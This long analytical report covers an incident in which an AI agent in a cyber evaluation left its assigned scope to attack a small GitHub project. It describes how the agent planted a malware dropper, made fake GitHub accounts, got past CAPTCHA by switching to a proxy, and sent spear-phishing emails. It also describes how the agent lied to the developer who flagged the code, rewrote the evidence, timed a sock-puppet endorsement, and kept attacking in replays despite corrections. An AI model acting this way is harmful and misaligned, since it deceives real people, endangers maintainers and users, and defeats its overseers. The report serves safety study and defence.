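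The delay is some of the clearest evidence of deception in the case. It had no technical purpose, and the agent chose it because it expected a reader to correctly conclude that two simultaneous comments were coordinated. A false statement about code, by contrast, can be one of the many mistakes language models make. The wording comes from a summary of the agent's reasoning, so the original may differ, but a summariser is unlikely to have invented the plan. The plan doesn't settle what the agent believed about the people reading the thread.

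The thanks served the same purpose. Open-source contributors routinely thank people who review their code, so the message looked ordinary. But miraholt31 also used it to influence how the maintainer saw Brandt's comment, adding the word "independent" when Brandt had claimed only to have read the code.

Creating her probably took the agent little effort. In the notes that Järviniemi and colleagues published, the agent blamed its two account suspensions on disposable email addresses. By its third attempt, it had written down a sign-up method that worked, including the script. According to The Hacker News, it had failed GitHub's CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, when it connected through Tor. It then switched to a proxy, a server that relays traffic, and GitHub didn't show it a CAPTCHA.

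### Why a second reviewer is persuasive

Before Brandt arrived, only Demir had no obvious interest in the outcome of the dispute. He lost this advantage when she joined, because she too appeared to want only a working program.

An honest second review is some evidence that code is clean. If, to use invented numbers, a competent reviewer approves nine in ten clean changes and three in ten that hide malware, approval is three times as likely for clean code as for malicious code. A maintainer who had thought the two equally likely should then put the chance that the code is clean at 75%. But an account controlled by the code's author will approve it whatever it contains, so that approval should not change the estimate. A maintainer would therefore be wrong to treat lbrandt-dev's approval like a real reviewer's.

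Brandt also made it more awkward for the maintainer to reject the change. The maintainer would now be turning away both miraholt31, an unknown contributor, and a user who seemed to be waiting for the fix. The person objecting was also now outnumbered.

A careful reader could have checked Brandt's GitHub profile for public activity, which an engineer who uses a niche program and reviews other people's code would usually have. The reader could also have looked for earlier signs of Brandt's interest in myNetwork, such as a bug report or a question. The maintainer's releases had so few downloads that it was very unlikely a user would notice the dispute, study the code and publish a favourable review within minutes of the rebuttal. The delay was supposed to make Brandt look independent, but it was probably too short for a project this small.

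None of this would have been conclusive, because many honest developers have nearly empty profiles. Demir himself had come to GitHub to build up a portfolio, so a maintainer who ignored everyone without a track record might have ignored the one person who was right.

The content of the review was a better thing to check. Demir had alleged that the code contained a particular kind of mechanism. A reviewer who disagreed could have named the lines in question, explained what they did, and said which version of the branch she had read. The version mattered because the contributor was rewriting the branch's history. The Hacker News mentions the force-push before the endorsement, and Deutscher writes that the second account argued for the revised code. If that order is right, some of what Demir had seen may have been gone from the diff by the time Brandt claimed to find nothing in it. Her claim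 would still have been false, because the replacement also contained a payload.

The endorsement also had no formal effect. Projects on GitHub can require an approving review before anyone merges a change, and only reviews from people with permission to edit the repository count. Brandt had no such permission and could only try to influence someone who did. An outside commenter quoted by Cyber Daily recommends this kind of protection, along with independent review and alerts about changes to release processes, arguing that communities now need safeguards against messages that appear "credible and informed". But a rule requiring a second trusted reviewer is hard to follow on a project with a single maintainer, because there may not be one.

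### Emails and files

The agent was also emailing both developers under its invented names. AISI's technical report, as Willison quotes it, calls this spear-phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular person. The agent used the emails to deliver malicious content and to try to persuade the developers to accept the code.

Much of this seems to have happened before Demir's warning. AISI's diagram lists the emails among the attacks aimed at getting the code merged and shows the cover-up after the malware's discovery in a separate panel. Bot Mutiny's summary of Anthropic's account also describes the agent emailing the maintainers early on, posing as a human user. After the warning, the sock puppet sent another email vouching for the change, as well as its public comment.

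Demir could read and answer lbrandt-dev's public endorsement on GitHub, but he could not see or answer the private one, which was emailed to the maintainer. The email contained no new evidence about the code, but a maintainer who received both endorsements might have taken it as a sign that Brandt cared about the project.

The agent's notes from before the pull request show that it had trouble sending email. It had tried a web service that forwards online form submissions to an email address. The service works only after the owner of the address clicks a confirmation link, and nobody had clicked it. If somebody did, the agent intended to send a prompt injection with a link to its fake network diagnostic. It was also considering mentioning the maintainer's username in GitHub comments, which would have made GitHub email the maintainer notifications.

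According to AISI's public account, the agent used an online file-transfer service to send messages and files meant to get the recipients or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. Such services usually email the recipient a download link with a note from the sender. An attacker's email therefore comes from a legitimate company, and the harmful file sits on that company's servers.

This may explain why the sources count the emails differently. AISI's diagram lists emails to both developers "plus five file transfers", while NSFOCUS counts five targeted emails to one developer. If each transfer produced an email, both sources could be describing the same five messages.

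NSFOCUS also reports that the agent signed one message with a Danish name to seem more credible to a Danish-speaking maintainer. If so, the agent was adapting its identities to the people it wrote to, not just inventing a name to fill in a sign-up form. That would fit its earlier research into both developers.

If one of the malicious files had given the agent the GitHub credentials it was seeking, it would no longer have mattered whether anyone believed Lena Brandt.

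### Had anything like this happened before?

Gooding quotes the technical report as saying that this was the first time AISI had seen "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person, unprompted, in the real world. The claim covers only AISI's own experience. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* applies "unprompted" to the attacks. AISI had asked the agent to hack a set of simulated networks, but not to attack outsiders or deceive anyone.

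According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic likewise had not seen its own models use this kind of social engineering against real people in any previous incident or internal evaluation, and called it "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic judged the case about as serious overall as another test, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. It considered the dishonesty worse in the myNetwork case, but the overreach somewhat less severe because the agent had first tried permitted methods, which the faulty instructions made almost certain to fail.

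People used sock puppets in open source projects before AI agents existed. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. From late 2021, an account named Jia Tan sent the project useful patches. On the project's public mailing list in 2022, accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share or hand over control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer, and versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it while investigating unusually slow logins and disclosed it on the oss-security mailing list on 29 March 2024. Many people who have studied the messages suspect that Kumar and Ens were sock puppets, but nobody has proved it.

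In the myNetwork case, the agent used much the same method, offering useful code from one identity and applying social pressure from another. The largest difference is that Jia Tan worked for more than two years to earn trust, while the agent's entire run lasted less than a day and a half. This made the agent's identities weaker, because they had no history that a maintainer could examine. But an attacker who can try again every day may not need nearly as high a success rate as one who works for two years on a single project.

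An AI agent had put public pressure on a maintainer before. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, described the case on his blog. In February 2026 he closed a pull request from an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to be involved in contributions. The agent looked into his past work and published an article accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh saw this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent later published an apology. Its attack was more personal than anything miraholt31 is known to have written about Demir, but the code it proposed was a speed improvement and it did not pretend to be human.

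In another 2026 case, an agent did persuade developers to merge a faulty patch into the installer of Fedora, a widely used version of Linux. An agent's arguments can therefore be enough to get bad code past human reviewers, even in a project much larger than myNetwork. Accepting a fluent explanation in place of a test is the same mistake whether the contributor is malicious or merely wrong.

These cases make it hard to call the myNetwork agent's individual tactics new. People had probably used sock puppets to gain control of an open-source project, one agent had tried to pressure a maintainer, and another had got bad code into a release by arguing for it. AISI's claim holds up in a narrower form, because it is new for one agent to combine such tactics in defence of malware it had written itself. When Demir exposed the malware, the agent lied to him about it, replaced the evidence and produced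 a false witness, though nobody had told it to do any of this.

At least one other model has also invented identities. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through simulated hacking challenges in which they could attack outsiders. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of 200 runs and went on to influence a simulated human reviewer in 11. It might have done so more often in longer tests, since most of its runs reached the limit on how much text it could handle. Because these were simulations, they do not prove that Opus 4.8 would have done the same to Demir, but they make it unlikely that the July run was an isolated case.

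Five experts in cybersecurity and AI safety told Reuters that the invented multi-person conversation showed that AI models could mount sophisticated efforts to trick people. Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting senior research fellow in the Department of War Studies at King's College London, said the case "crossed the line from autonomous hacking to interactive deception". The deception was interactive because the agent read Demir's objection, answered it and changed both its code and its story as the argument went on.

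Maxie Reynolds, a security expert, was struck by how strategic the agent had been in trying to trick Demir. "This is the future of social-engineering attacks," she said. The planned delay before Brandt's comment supports her view that the agent was strategic. But this case is not enough to support her forecast, because the strategy failed and parts of it were clumsy. The agent denied that any suspicious code existed and then claimed to have left it there by accident, which an experienced con artist probably would not have done.

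Piergiorgio Ladisa, a software supply chain security researcher, was more concerned about the number of attacks. He pointed out that hackers had tried at least once before to trick an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code, and said that autonomous agents could "dramatically increase the scale" of such attempts. The myNetwork run gives some support to this worry. A human team pressuring a hundred projects at once would have to write and keep track of several personas for each. The agent ran its personas during a hacking task, and the sign-up instructions in its notes would have worked for the next task too.

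## What stopped the attack, and how close did it come to succeeding?

Demir's warning and the maintainer's refusal stopped the attack on myNetwork. AISI discovered the attack separately, through an alert about Tor traffic on the morning of 28 July, and shut down its tests. The shutdown protected anyone the agents might have targeted next, but it probably made no difference to the pull request.

### The warning, the rejection and the alert

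myNetwork's creator rejected the update after Demir's warning. Reuters reports that the creator "eventually agreed" with Demir and wrote that they had rejected it "for security reasons". According to SC Media, the maintainer, whose GitHub username is ancaferro, also confirmed that the code contained a malicious dropper. Neither story gives the time of the rejection or explains how the maintainer checked the code.

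AISI's evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and quickly found the pull request, so the agent had already opened it when the alert came. AISI declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. It also withdrew its staff's access to the most capable models, which SC Media lists as Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI later attributed unsanctioned actions to only two of these models, but it had not reviewed the other runs when it withdrew access.

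AISI does not say whether the pull request was still open when its staff found it. According to Deutscher, the agent was still pressing for approval when it ran out of tokens, which suggests the pull request was open. But the agent was so persistent that it may have kept arguing after the maintainer closed the discussion.

If the agent did run out of tokens, its run ended before AISI stopped the others, so the shutdown did not affect the argument with Demir. Stopping the agent also would not have removed its code from GitHub. A pull request stays open when its author stops responding, so the maintainer could still have merged it a week later.

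AISI worked with GitHub to notify the affected users before it published its report on 4 August. Nothing suggests that AISI reached the maintainer before the maintainer rejected the pull request, and the stated reason for rejecting it matches Demir's warning. The maintainer most likely acted on that warning without knowing that AISI was involved.

### Who deserves the credit?

According to AISI's post, "a human maintainer caught and refused to approve the malicious code." The Hacker News credits "a human who read the diff and said so in public", meaning Demir. The evidence suggests that Demir caught the code and the maintainer refused to approve it.

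AISI's material is consistent with this. Its diagram and post both mention the public challenge, although the post leaves the challenger out of its sentence about who caught the code.

The maintainer may have had doubts before Demir wrote anything, or may not have opened the pull request yet. No source reports an earlier objection, and the word "eventually" suggests that the maintainer took some time to decide. Reuters could not reach the maintainer for comment, so it is unclear whether the agent had fooled the maintainer before Demir's warning.

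It is also unclear what the maintainer would have done without Demir. When AISI later questioned Mythos 5, the model described the maintainer's pull requests as "self-opened and self-merged" within about a minute, with no outside collaborators. It concluded from this that the maintainer was a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues reject that conclusion but do not dispute the observation. They redacted the repository's name, so it may not be myNetwork. People also merge their own work much faster than a stranger's. Still, if the pattern held for myNetwork, no second person normally read new code before it entered the project.

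Other evidence suggests that the maintainer might have ignored the pull request. An outsider's earlier bug report had received no answer. Järviniemi and colleagues also described the maintainer as dormant and unlikely to merge anything in one of the corrections they wrote into the agent's notes. But they wrote that correction for an experiment, so it is weak evidence about a real person, and the maintainer did eventually respond.

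SC Media says Demir "helped stop" the attack, which is about right. He found the malware and stood by his warning, but he had no power to reject the code. The maintainer rejected it against the advice of two apparent users, even though that meant giving up a working fix.

AISI deserves credit for containing the wider incident quickly once it knew. Its statement that "we identified this behaviour through our own procedures" accurately describes how it found out, but by then Demir had probably already identified the malware in public, without access to AISI's records.

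### What a merge would have done

A merge would have endangered the program's developers first, probably starting with the maintainer. With a GitHub login saved on the maintainer's computer, the agent could have approved its own later changes and altered the maintainer's other projects, such as myPhotos, without persuading anyone.

The attack would next have reached people who downloaded the installers. The dropper stayed inactive during automatic checks, so a release containing it could have looked normal until somebody ran the program on their own computer.

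None of the sources gives the number of myNetwork users. AISI calls it "publicly used", which could apply to almost any project on GitHub. The closest figure comes from Mythos 5, which cited two or three downloads per release for one of the maintainer's projects and called that project a "tiny hobby repo". That figure excludes people who copied the source code directly and may include automated downloads. If it applies to myNetwork, a bad release would have reached a handful of people in its first days.

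Piergiorgio Ladisa's warning that the consequences of such a compromise "can be extremely serious" is about supply-chain attacks in general. For myNetwork, the worst realistic outcome was probably the loss of the maintainer's own computer and accounts.

AISI's alert would also have limited the damage. Its staff found the pull request soon after they began looking, so they would presumably have found a merged one just as quickly and warned the maintainer. If the infected computers received their commands from AISI's test machine, isolating that machine would have cut them off from the agent. But the malware would have stayed on those computers until their owners removed it.

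Even a successful merge would have brought the agent no closer to the flag, because nothing in the cyber range used the maintainer's releases.

### Was anyone harmed?

AISI wrote in August that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". The technical report passage that Willison quotes has a similar qualification, "to the best of our knowledge". In October, AISI (2026) dropped the qualification and wrote that "no real-world harm was caused". The investigation it released that day was about why Mythos 5 had attacked and did not involve a new search for victims, so the August wording is safer.

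AISI is well placed to judge part of this because it has the agents' transcripts, which should show whether an infected computer reported back during a run. The transcripts are less useful for establishing what happened afterwards, such as whether somebody copied the malicious code and ran it a few days later.

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in nine runs "impacted real people and organizations". This is compatible with AISI's finding, because AISI also records that some actions had a limited real-world effect in contained circumstances, including the agent's brief access to a tester's sandbox. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' conduct had broken its terms of service, and had to help AISI clear up what the agents had left behind.

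The attack also wasted people's time. Demir had to defend a correct warning and came to doubt himself, and the maintainer had to deal with a malicious contributor on what seems to be a hobby project. AISI evidently does not count this as harm. It is minor compared with a stolen account, but "no harm" is slightly generous, since an agent lied to several people who had not agreed to take part.

The attack failed because other people refused to cooperate. The agent had not abandoned it, so the lack of serious damage does not make its conduct any better. Constantin reports AISI's finding of no harm alongside Anthropic's description of the episode as "a serious failure of alignment".

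### How narrow was the margin?

AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, where there should have been a technical barrier. It does not specify which cases. There is good evidence that vigilance stopped the pull request, but how close it came to succeeding is harder to judge, because that depends on how carefully the maintainer would have read the diff without a warning.

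The attack became much less likely to succeed after Demir's warning, because the maintainer then had a specific accusation to check and the contributor's explanations contradicted each other.

AISI's claim is stronger for the attack as a whole, because the bug reports, the prompt injection and the emails each needed only one mistake by a person or a coding assistant.

Several technical barriers might have stopped the agent earlier:

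| Barrier | Whose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet access | AISI | Absent from this test |
| Live monitoring of the agents | AISI | Absent |
| Cyber classifiers | Anthropic | AISI had switched them off |
| General security monitoring | AISI | Raised the alert on 28 July, after the agent had opened the pull request |
| Account suspensions | GitHub | Stopped two accounts but not the third |
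| CAPTCHA at sign-up | GitHub | Stopped the agent on Tor but did not appear when it used a proxy |
| Automatic checks on the code | myNetwork | The dropper was written to stay inactive during them |
| Permission to merge | GitHub and the maintainer | Held |

The agent never obtained permission to merge, which is an exception to AISI's description. But requiring permission only passes the decision to someone who has it, so this barrier still depends on that person's judgement.

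The missing limits on internet access are the hardest gap to excuse, because AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. GitHub hosts many of the hacking tools that AISI wanted the agents to download, so AISI would have had to allow downloads from the site while preventing the agents from creating accounts or posting.

Live monitoring would probably have helped, since the agent wrote out its plan to make Lena Brandt's comment look independent. Monitoring alone might not have been enough. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident in which Anthropic's monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model's faulty reasoning made that conduct look justified.

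AISI was also somewhat lucky to get the alert it did. The agent triggered it by using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, but got its working account through a different proxy. If the agent had tried that proxy first, general monitoring might have detected nothing that morning. However, the first Tor sign-ups probably came before the pull request, so a system that blocked Tor immediately might have exposed the agent before it submitted any code.

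AISI's later simulations support its emphasis on technical barriers. In the runs where Mythos 5 did not complete a supply-chain attack, it mostly reasoned about practical obstacles, such as being unable to create a GitHub account or send email. Opus 5 instead mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. With a model like Mythos 5, a working CAPTCHA or a blocked email connection may be the only thing that prevents an attempt.

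## Did the agent know that it was deceiving real people?

The agent knew that what it told people about its code was false. It is less clear whether the agent believed those people were real, and later experiments suggest that better information would often not have stopped it.

If the agent believed it was dealing with invented characters, it would have made false statements but would not have meant to deceive real people. It could still be dangerous if it would have done the same to people it knew were real.

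Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. Researchers read its reasoning, ask it questions, and change the information it is given to see whether it acts differently. Each method has weaknesses. A model doesn't always write down what influences it, and its answer to a question may not match what it would do during a task.

### The false statements

Posting as miraholt31, the agent denied that the pull request downloaded or executed anything. It had written the code itself, and its notes had described the mechanism it later denied. Afterwards, it replaced the payload and timed a false witness's appearance so that the witness would look independent. A language model can misdescribe code by accident, but the notes and the later actions make that explanation unlikely here.

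*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) sums up Anthropic's October findings as "severe overreach and dishonesty". The charge of overreach, or going beyond what the task allows, holds whatever the agent believed about the maintainer, because the instructions named the networks to attack and even a made-up developer on GitHub would have been out of scope. The charge of dishonesty is more serious if the agent thought it was addressing an outsider.

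The line "I don't think your warning is fair" does little to show whether the agent knew it was deceiving real people. The agent was playing a contributor who felt wronged, and it could have written this whether it thought it was addressing a real person or a character in an exercise. The same is true whether it was answering Demir, which seems more likely, or the maintainer.

### The "mixed picture"

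In August AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed in a fictional scenario. It called its analysis so far "a mixed picture".

The agent's notes are evidence that it thought the targets belonged to the exercise. In them, it used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the environment. Järviniemi and colleagues considered this wording so misleading that they replaced it before running any experiments.

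The agent's first plan is better evidence of what it believed than the words it used. It could have written a label without believing it, but its original payload relied on a test machine that was unreachable from the internet, so the payload could work only if the agent's theory was right.

The notes also described the maintainer as an AI agent, which is a separate mistake, because either a human or an AI can maintain a project, whether or not it is part of a test. The important question is whether the agent thought it was attacking an outsider. The word "persona" suggests that it did not, at least at that stage.

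Other evidence suggests that the agent did know. GitHub had suspended two of its accounts, and the agent had used a proxy to get past the site's sign-up checks, so the service was actively resisting it. Demir then appeared, a stranger who did not obviously fit the agent's theory. The agent also got into a tester's container, which was not part of the range.

None of this is decisive, because the designers of an exercise could have put a staged developer and a staged bystander on the real GitHub. The agent might therefore have recognized that the site was real but mistakenly believed that the maintainer was staged.

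Mythos 5's recorded reasoning in AISI's later simulations suggests both that real people were involved and that the situation was staged, sometimes in the same passage. In one replay of the incident, it considered planting hidden instructions in a public discussion. It wrote that a real user was active there and that it should be "careful", but then discounted the risk to that user on the grounds that the set-up was "presumably staged".

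In a separate set of simulated hacking challenges, Mythos 5 reasoned in one run that a security certificate was genuine and that no test range could have it, so it must be talking to the "REAL GITHUB". Elsewhere in that set, it correctly concluded that the range was impersonating GitHub "WHOLESALE", as AISI was simulating GitHub. Across these challenges, Mythos 5 wrote more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, and it still attacked more often than any other model.

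In those challenges, Mythos 5 mentioned possible real-world harm in only 40% of the runs in which it attacked. In replays of the July incident, the share ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model. The written reasoning in the remaining runs contains no sign that the model considered whether anyone could get hurt, so there may not have been a definite belief behind every attack.

The original July transcript contained a passage refusing to continue, but this probably does not show that the agent had qualms and overrode them. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar refusals in 15% to 45% of replays that used summarised reasoning, depending on the model. They attribute the refusals to the separate model that writes the summaries.

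### Arguments that favoured carrying on

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in a form of motivated reasoning, which means arriving at a convenient conclusion whether or not the evidence supports it. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, its commonest arguments were the weak inferences that had led the agent to myNetwork in the first place. Some of the rarer ones were stranger:

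- In 12% of its answers it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment. Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.
- In 17% it argued that no responsible designer would authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be one. The premise is a good reason to leave the maintainer alone.
- In 2% it cited the bug report or pull request that it had posted itself.
- In 1% it took the agreement between independent sources about dates as a mark of a careful simulation, though the real internet would look the same.

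The researchers base their diagnosis on two main findings. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than any other model they tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain these justifications. And every clearly invalid justification they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, and this view allowed the attack to continue.

The second ground is weaker than it looks, because the maintainer was real and a true conclusion is easier to argue for without making mistakes. Even an unbiased model would probably have made most of its bad arguments for the false conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

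In a further experiment, the researchers gave Mythos 5 notes with 16 corrections, resumed the attack in 25 simulated runs, and asked the model after every turn whether the maintainer was real. As the attack went on, the model answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave more invalid arguments. The evidence generally did not support this shift. Opus 5 assessed what Mythos 5 had seen during the attack and judged that the new observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs, were neutral in six, and supported a link in one.

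This could happen without anything like a motive. A model continuing a long task reads its own earlier steps, and it may treat having already attacked someone as a sign that the attack is allowed. The answers that cited its own bug report are a small example. The result for the maintainer would be the same with or without a motive, since each step makes the next one look more legitimate.

Mythos 5 did no better when the researchers told it to investigate. After collecting information for several turns, it reported in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often reported that the maintainer was real. A simulator supplied the information, so it is not entirely clear what a careful investigator should have concluded.

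### Would better information have stopped it?

To test this, Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 corrections to the agent's notes from just before the pull request. Some were facts, such as that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and others were explicit statements that the maintainer was out of scope. They then had Mythos 5 continue from the corrected notes, with 25 runs of up to 50 turns at each of nine levels of correction. A simulator without internet access responded to its actions.

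With all 16 corrections in place, Mythos 5 continued attacking in every run, and the corrections made no visible difference to how often it continued. The researchers counted preparing an attack as attacking, so not all of these runs would have ended with a malicious pull request.

With about four corrections in its notes, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people. But when it continued its task from the same notes, it attacked anyway.

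This is indirect evidence about what the agent knew in July. Its own notes contained none of the corrections, so if somebody had stopped it just before the pull request and asked whether a real person was at risk, it would probably have answered wrongly more often than correctly. That counts against the simplest claim that it knew it was deceiving real people, but it is poor evidence of innocence, because the right answer would apparently have made little difference to what it did.

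Constantin's statement that Mythos 5 kept attacking "even after it was told its targets were real" refers to the replays. No account mentions anyone telling the agent this in July.

The researchers then added a section to the notes under a heading that included the words "DO NOT ATTACK". In it, they told the model to leave the two developers alone and to undo anything it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

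Three violations in 25 runs is alarming for an instruction this plain, but the model obeyed in the other 22. The prohibition did what 16 corrections had not, which suggests that the model responds more to being told what it may do than to learning whom it will hurt. The test was also somewhat artificial. The notes contradicted themselves, because they still listed the malicious pull request among the next steps. An operator would also normally put such a rule in the instructions, which models may treat as more authoritative than their own notes.

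Like Mythos 5, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three other Anthropic models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and did only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how the question is worded.

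### The package on PyPI

A useful comparison is an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a hacking exercise that a partner had built for Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines the case at length.

Mythos 5 had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. To register an email address, it tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked and published three versions of its package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

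Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic more or less accepted these statements and described this case and two similar ones as closer to operational failures. By September Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Researchers reran Mythos 5 from particular points in the transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

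The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the surrounding task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident, so the model could evidently recognise the signs outside the task. When the researchers questioned it about possible harm, it admitted more if they told it that no outside observer would see the answers.

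Several times in the transcript, Mythos 5 saw signs that it was on the real internet and noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. This may be the most revealing reasoning in either case, because the model had noticed the question and treated it as irrelevant to what it should do.

Anthropic also examined activity inside the model and found weak evidence that some of the model's statements about being in a simulation were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic does not rely heavily on this result.

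| | PyPI upload | myNetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake; the model was told it had none | Open on purpose |
| Targets in the instructions | No statement of which systems were in scope | Named networks, which did not include myNetwork |
| Concealment | Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence | The agent rewrote its code's history and posed as two people |
| Effect of clearer evidence | Little, until it was unambiguous | None visible in replays with 16 corrections |
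| What stopped it in replays | Unambiguous evidence of the real internet | An explicit ban, in 22 of 25 runs |

The agent had less excuse in the myNetwork case than in the PyPI upload. Nobody had told it that the internet was out of reach, and its instructions said which networks to attack. The concealment makes its conduct look worse in that respect, but doesn't show whether it believed it was deceiving real people, because an agent may also hide its actions from a simulated opponent.

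### The causes AISI proposes

AISI's basic explanation is that the task was hard and the agent kept looking for ways to complete it, some of which involved deceiving people.

The faulty instructions, which ruled out the intended way into the network, made this worse. AISI says there is good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards more "transgressive" solutions.

AISI also notes that nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering. The general instructions that Järviniemi and colleagues published describe the model as an expert in a hacking competition and don't mention people outside the contest. Agents obeyed an explicit ban in 22 runs, which suggests that one might well have prevented the attack on myNetwork. But an agent that leaves strangers alone only when given a specific ban isn't safe to use with open internet access, because nobody can list every stranger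 in advance.

AISI also provides the main counter-evidence, which is that some agents with correct instructions went out of scope too. The faulty text may still have affected how far an agent went, since both of the most serious Mythos 5 runs included it. The 19 unsanctioned actions range from exposing attack tools on the internet to inventing people, and something that causes the first may not be enough to cause the second.

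None of these causes explains why the model reasoned so badly about its targets. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training caused this. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks may favour reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish. The researchers call their evidence relatively indirect because they lack detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

Anthropic has that information, and its findings only partly support the theory. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. But the rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that the tasks were not directly encouraging it. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, though adding more training aimed at alignment (making a model reliably act as intended) reduced the problem on a separate test.

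### Confused, obedient or misaligned?

The most charitable explanation is that the agent confused fiction and reality. It was looking for an artificial flag in a simulated network, and it didn't realize that the developer it encountered was real and outside the exercise. Its notes and first payload fit this explanation well. But an agent that was only confused should stop when somebody corrects it, and in the replays Mythos 5 usually continued until the correction came as an order or the evidence was overwhelming.

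Others would blame the task. They would say AISI asked a model skilled at hacking to get a flag, gave it access to the whole internet, and the model did what it was asked. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Schneier compared such conduct to a genie granting a wish in a way nobody expected. This view explains the agent's persistence and the effect of an explicit ban, but not why models given similar tasks behaved so differently. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.5.

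A misaligned disposition explains more of the evidence, provided the term does not imply a secret plan. Anthropic describes biased reasoning and recklessness in the PyPI case, and found no goals beyond the assigned task. Both tendencies also fit the myNetwork agent, which had enough information to suspect that it was harming an outsider but went ahead without properly checking. "Reckless" therefore describes the agent better than "confused", and is better supported than the claim that it knowingly set out to deceive a real person.

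The tendency may also extend beyond hacking. Anthropic reports that Fable 5, which is the same underlying model, rationalised fixing prices in a business simulation after calling the practice unethical. One example is thin evidence, and Järviniemi and colleagues limit their conclusions to hacking challenges. Anthropic thinks the behaviour it saw is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack.

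Anthropic is assessing its own product and has a commercial interest in presenting the problem as serious but already largely fixed. Its September reversal counts in its favour, since the new account was more damaging than the old one, and it published the PyPI transcript so that others could check its analysis. AISI has an interest too, because it designed the test and finding fault with the model draws some attention away from faults in the set-up. The two also shared findings as they worked, and AISI used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run its simulations and classify the results. The evaluation group METR, which has agreed to review both cases, is better placed to give an outside view.

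The conflict of interest matters most for the claim that newer models are better. Constantin reports that in Anthropic's replays of the July incident, newer models began the same attack far less often. In Anthropic's earlier simulation of a misconfigured contest, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks improved training explains the difference. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI disagrees with Anthropic on this point, since the newer models may behave well partly because they realise that someone is testing them.

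AISI's caution is justified. In its simulated challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one. The 2% figure also makes the results for Mythos 5 easier to trust, because suspicion of a test rarely influenced its behavior.

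A few experiments could better separate the three readings. Researchers could reverse the incentive by giving the agent a task that it may finish only if the other person is real. A confused model would presumably keep mistaking real people for simulated ones, while a model that reasons toward whatever lets it finish the task would start making bad arguments that they are real. Researchers could also correct the faulty instructions and change nothing else, to measure how much of the July attack came from the impossible task. And they could look for the same excuses in long assignments unrelated to hacking, where neither a fictional setting nor a licence to attack could explain them.

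## How did Demir's part become public, and what has been done since?

AISI told Demir that he had been arguing with an AI agent but did not name him publicly. His name became public 16 days after AISI's disclosure, when Reuters published an interview with him.

### The private notices

According to Out-Law, AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority, on 28 July, the day of the Tor alert. SC Media lists GitHub, the maintainer, Demir, Anthropic and OpenAI among the parties AISI contacted.

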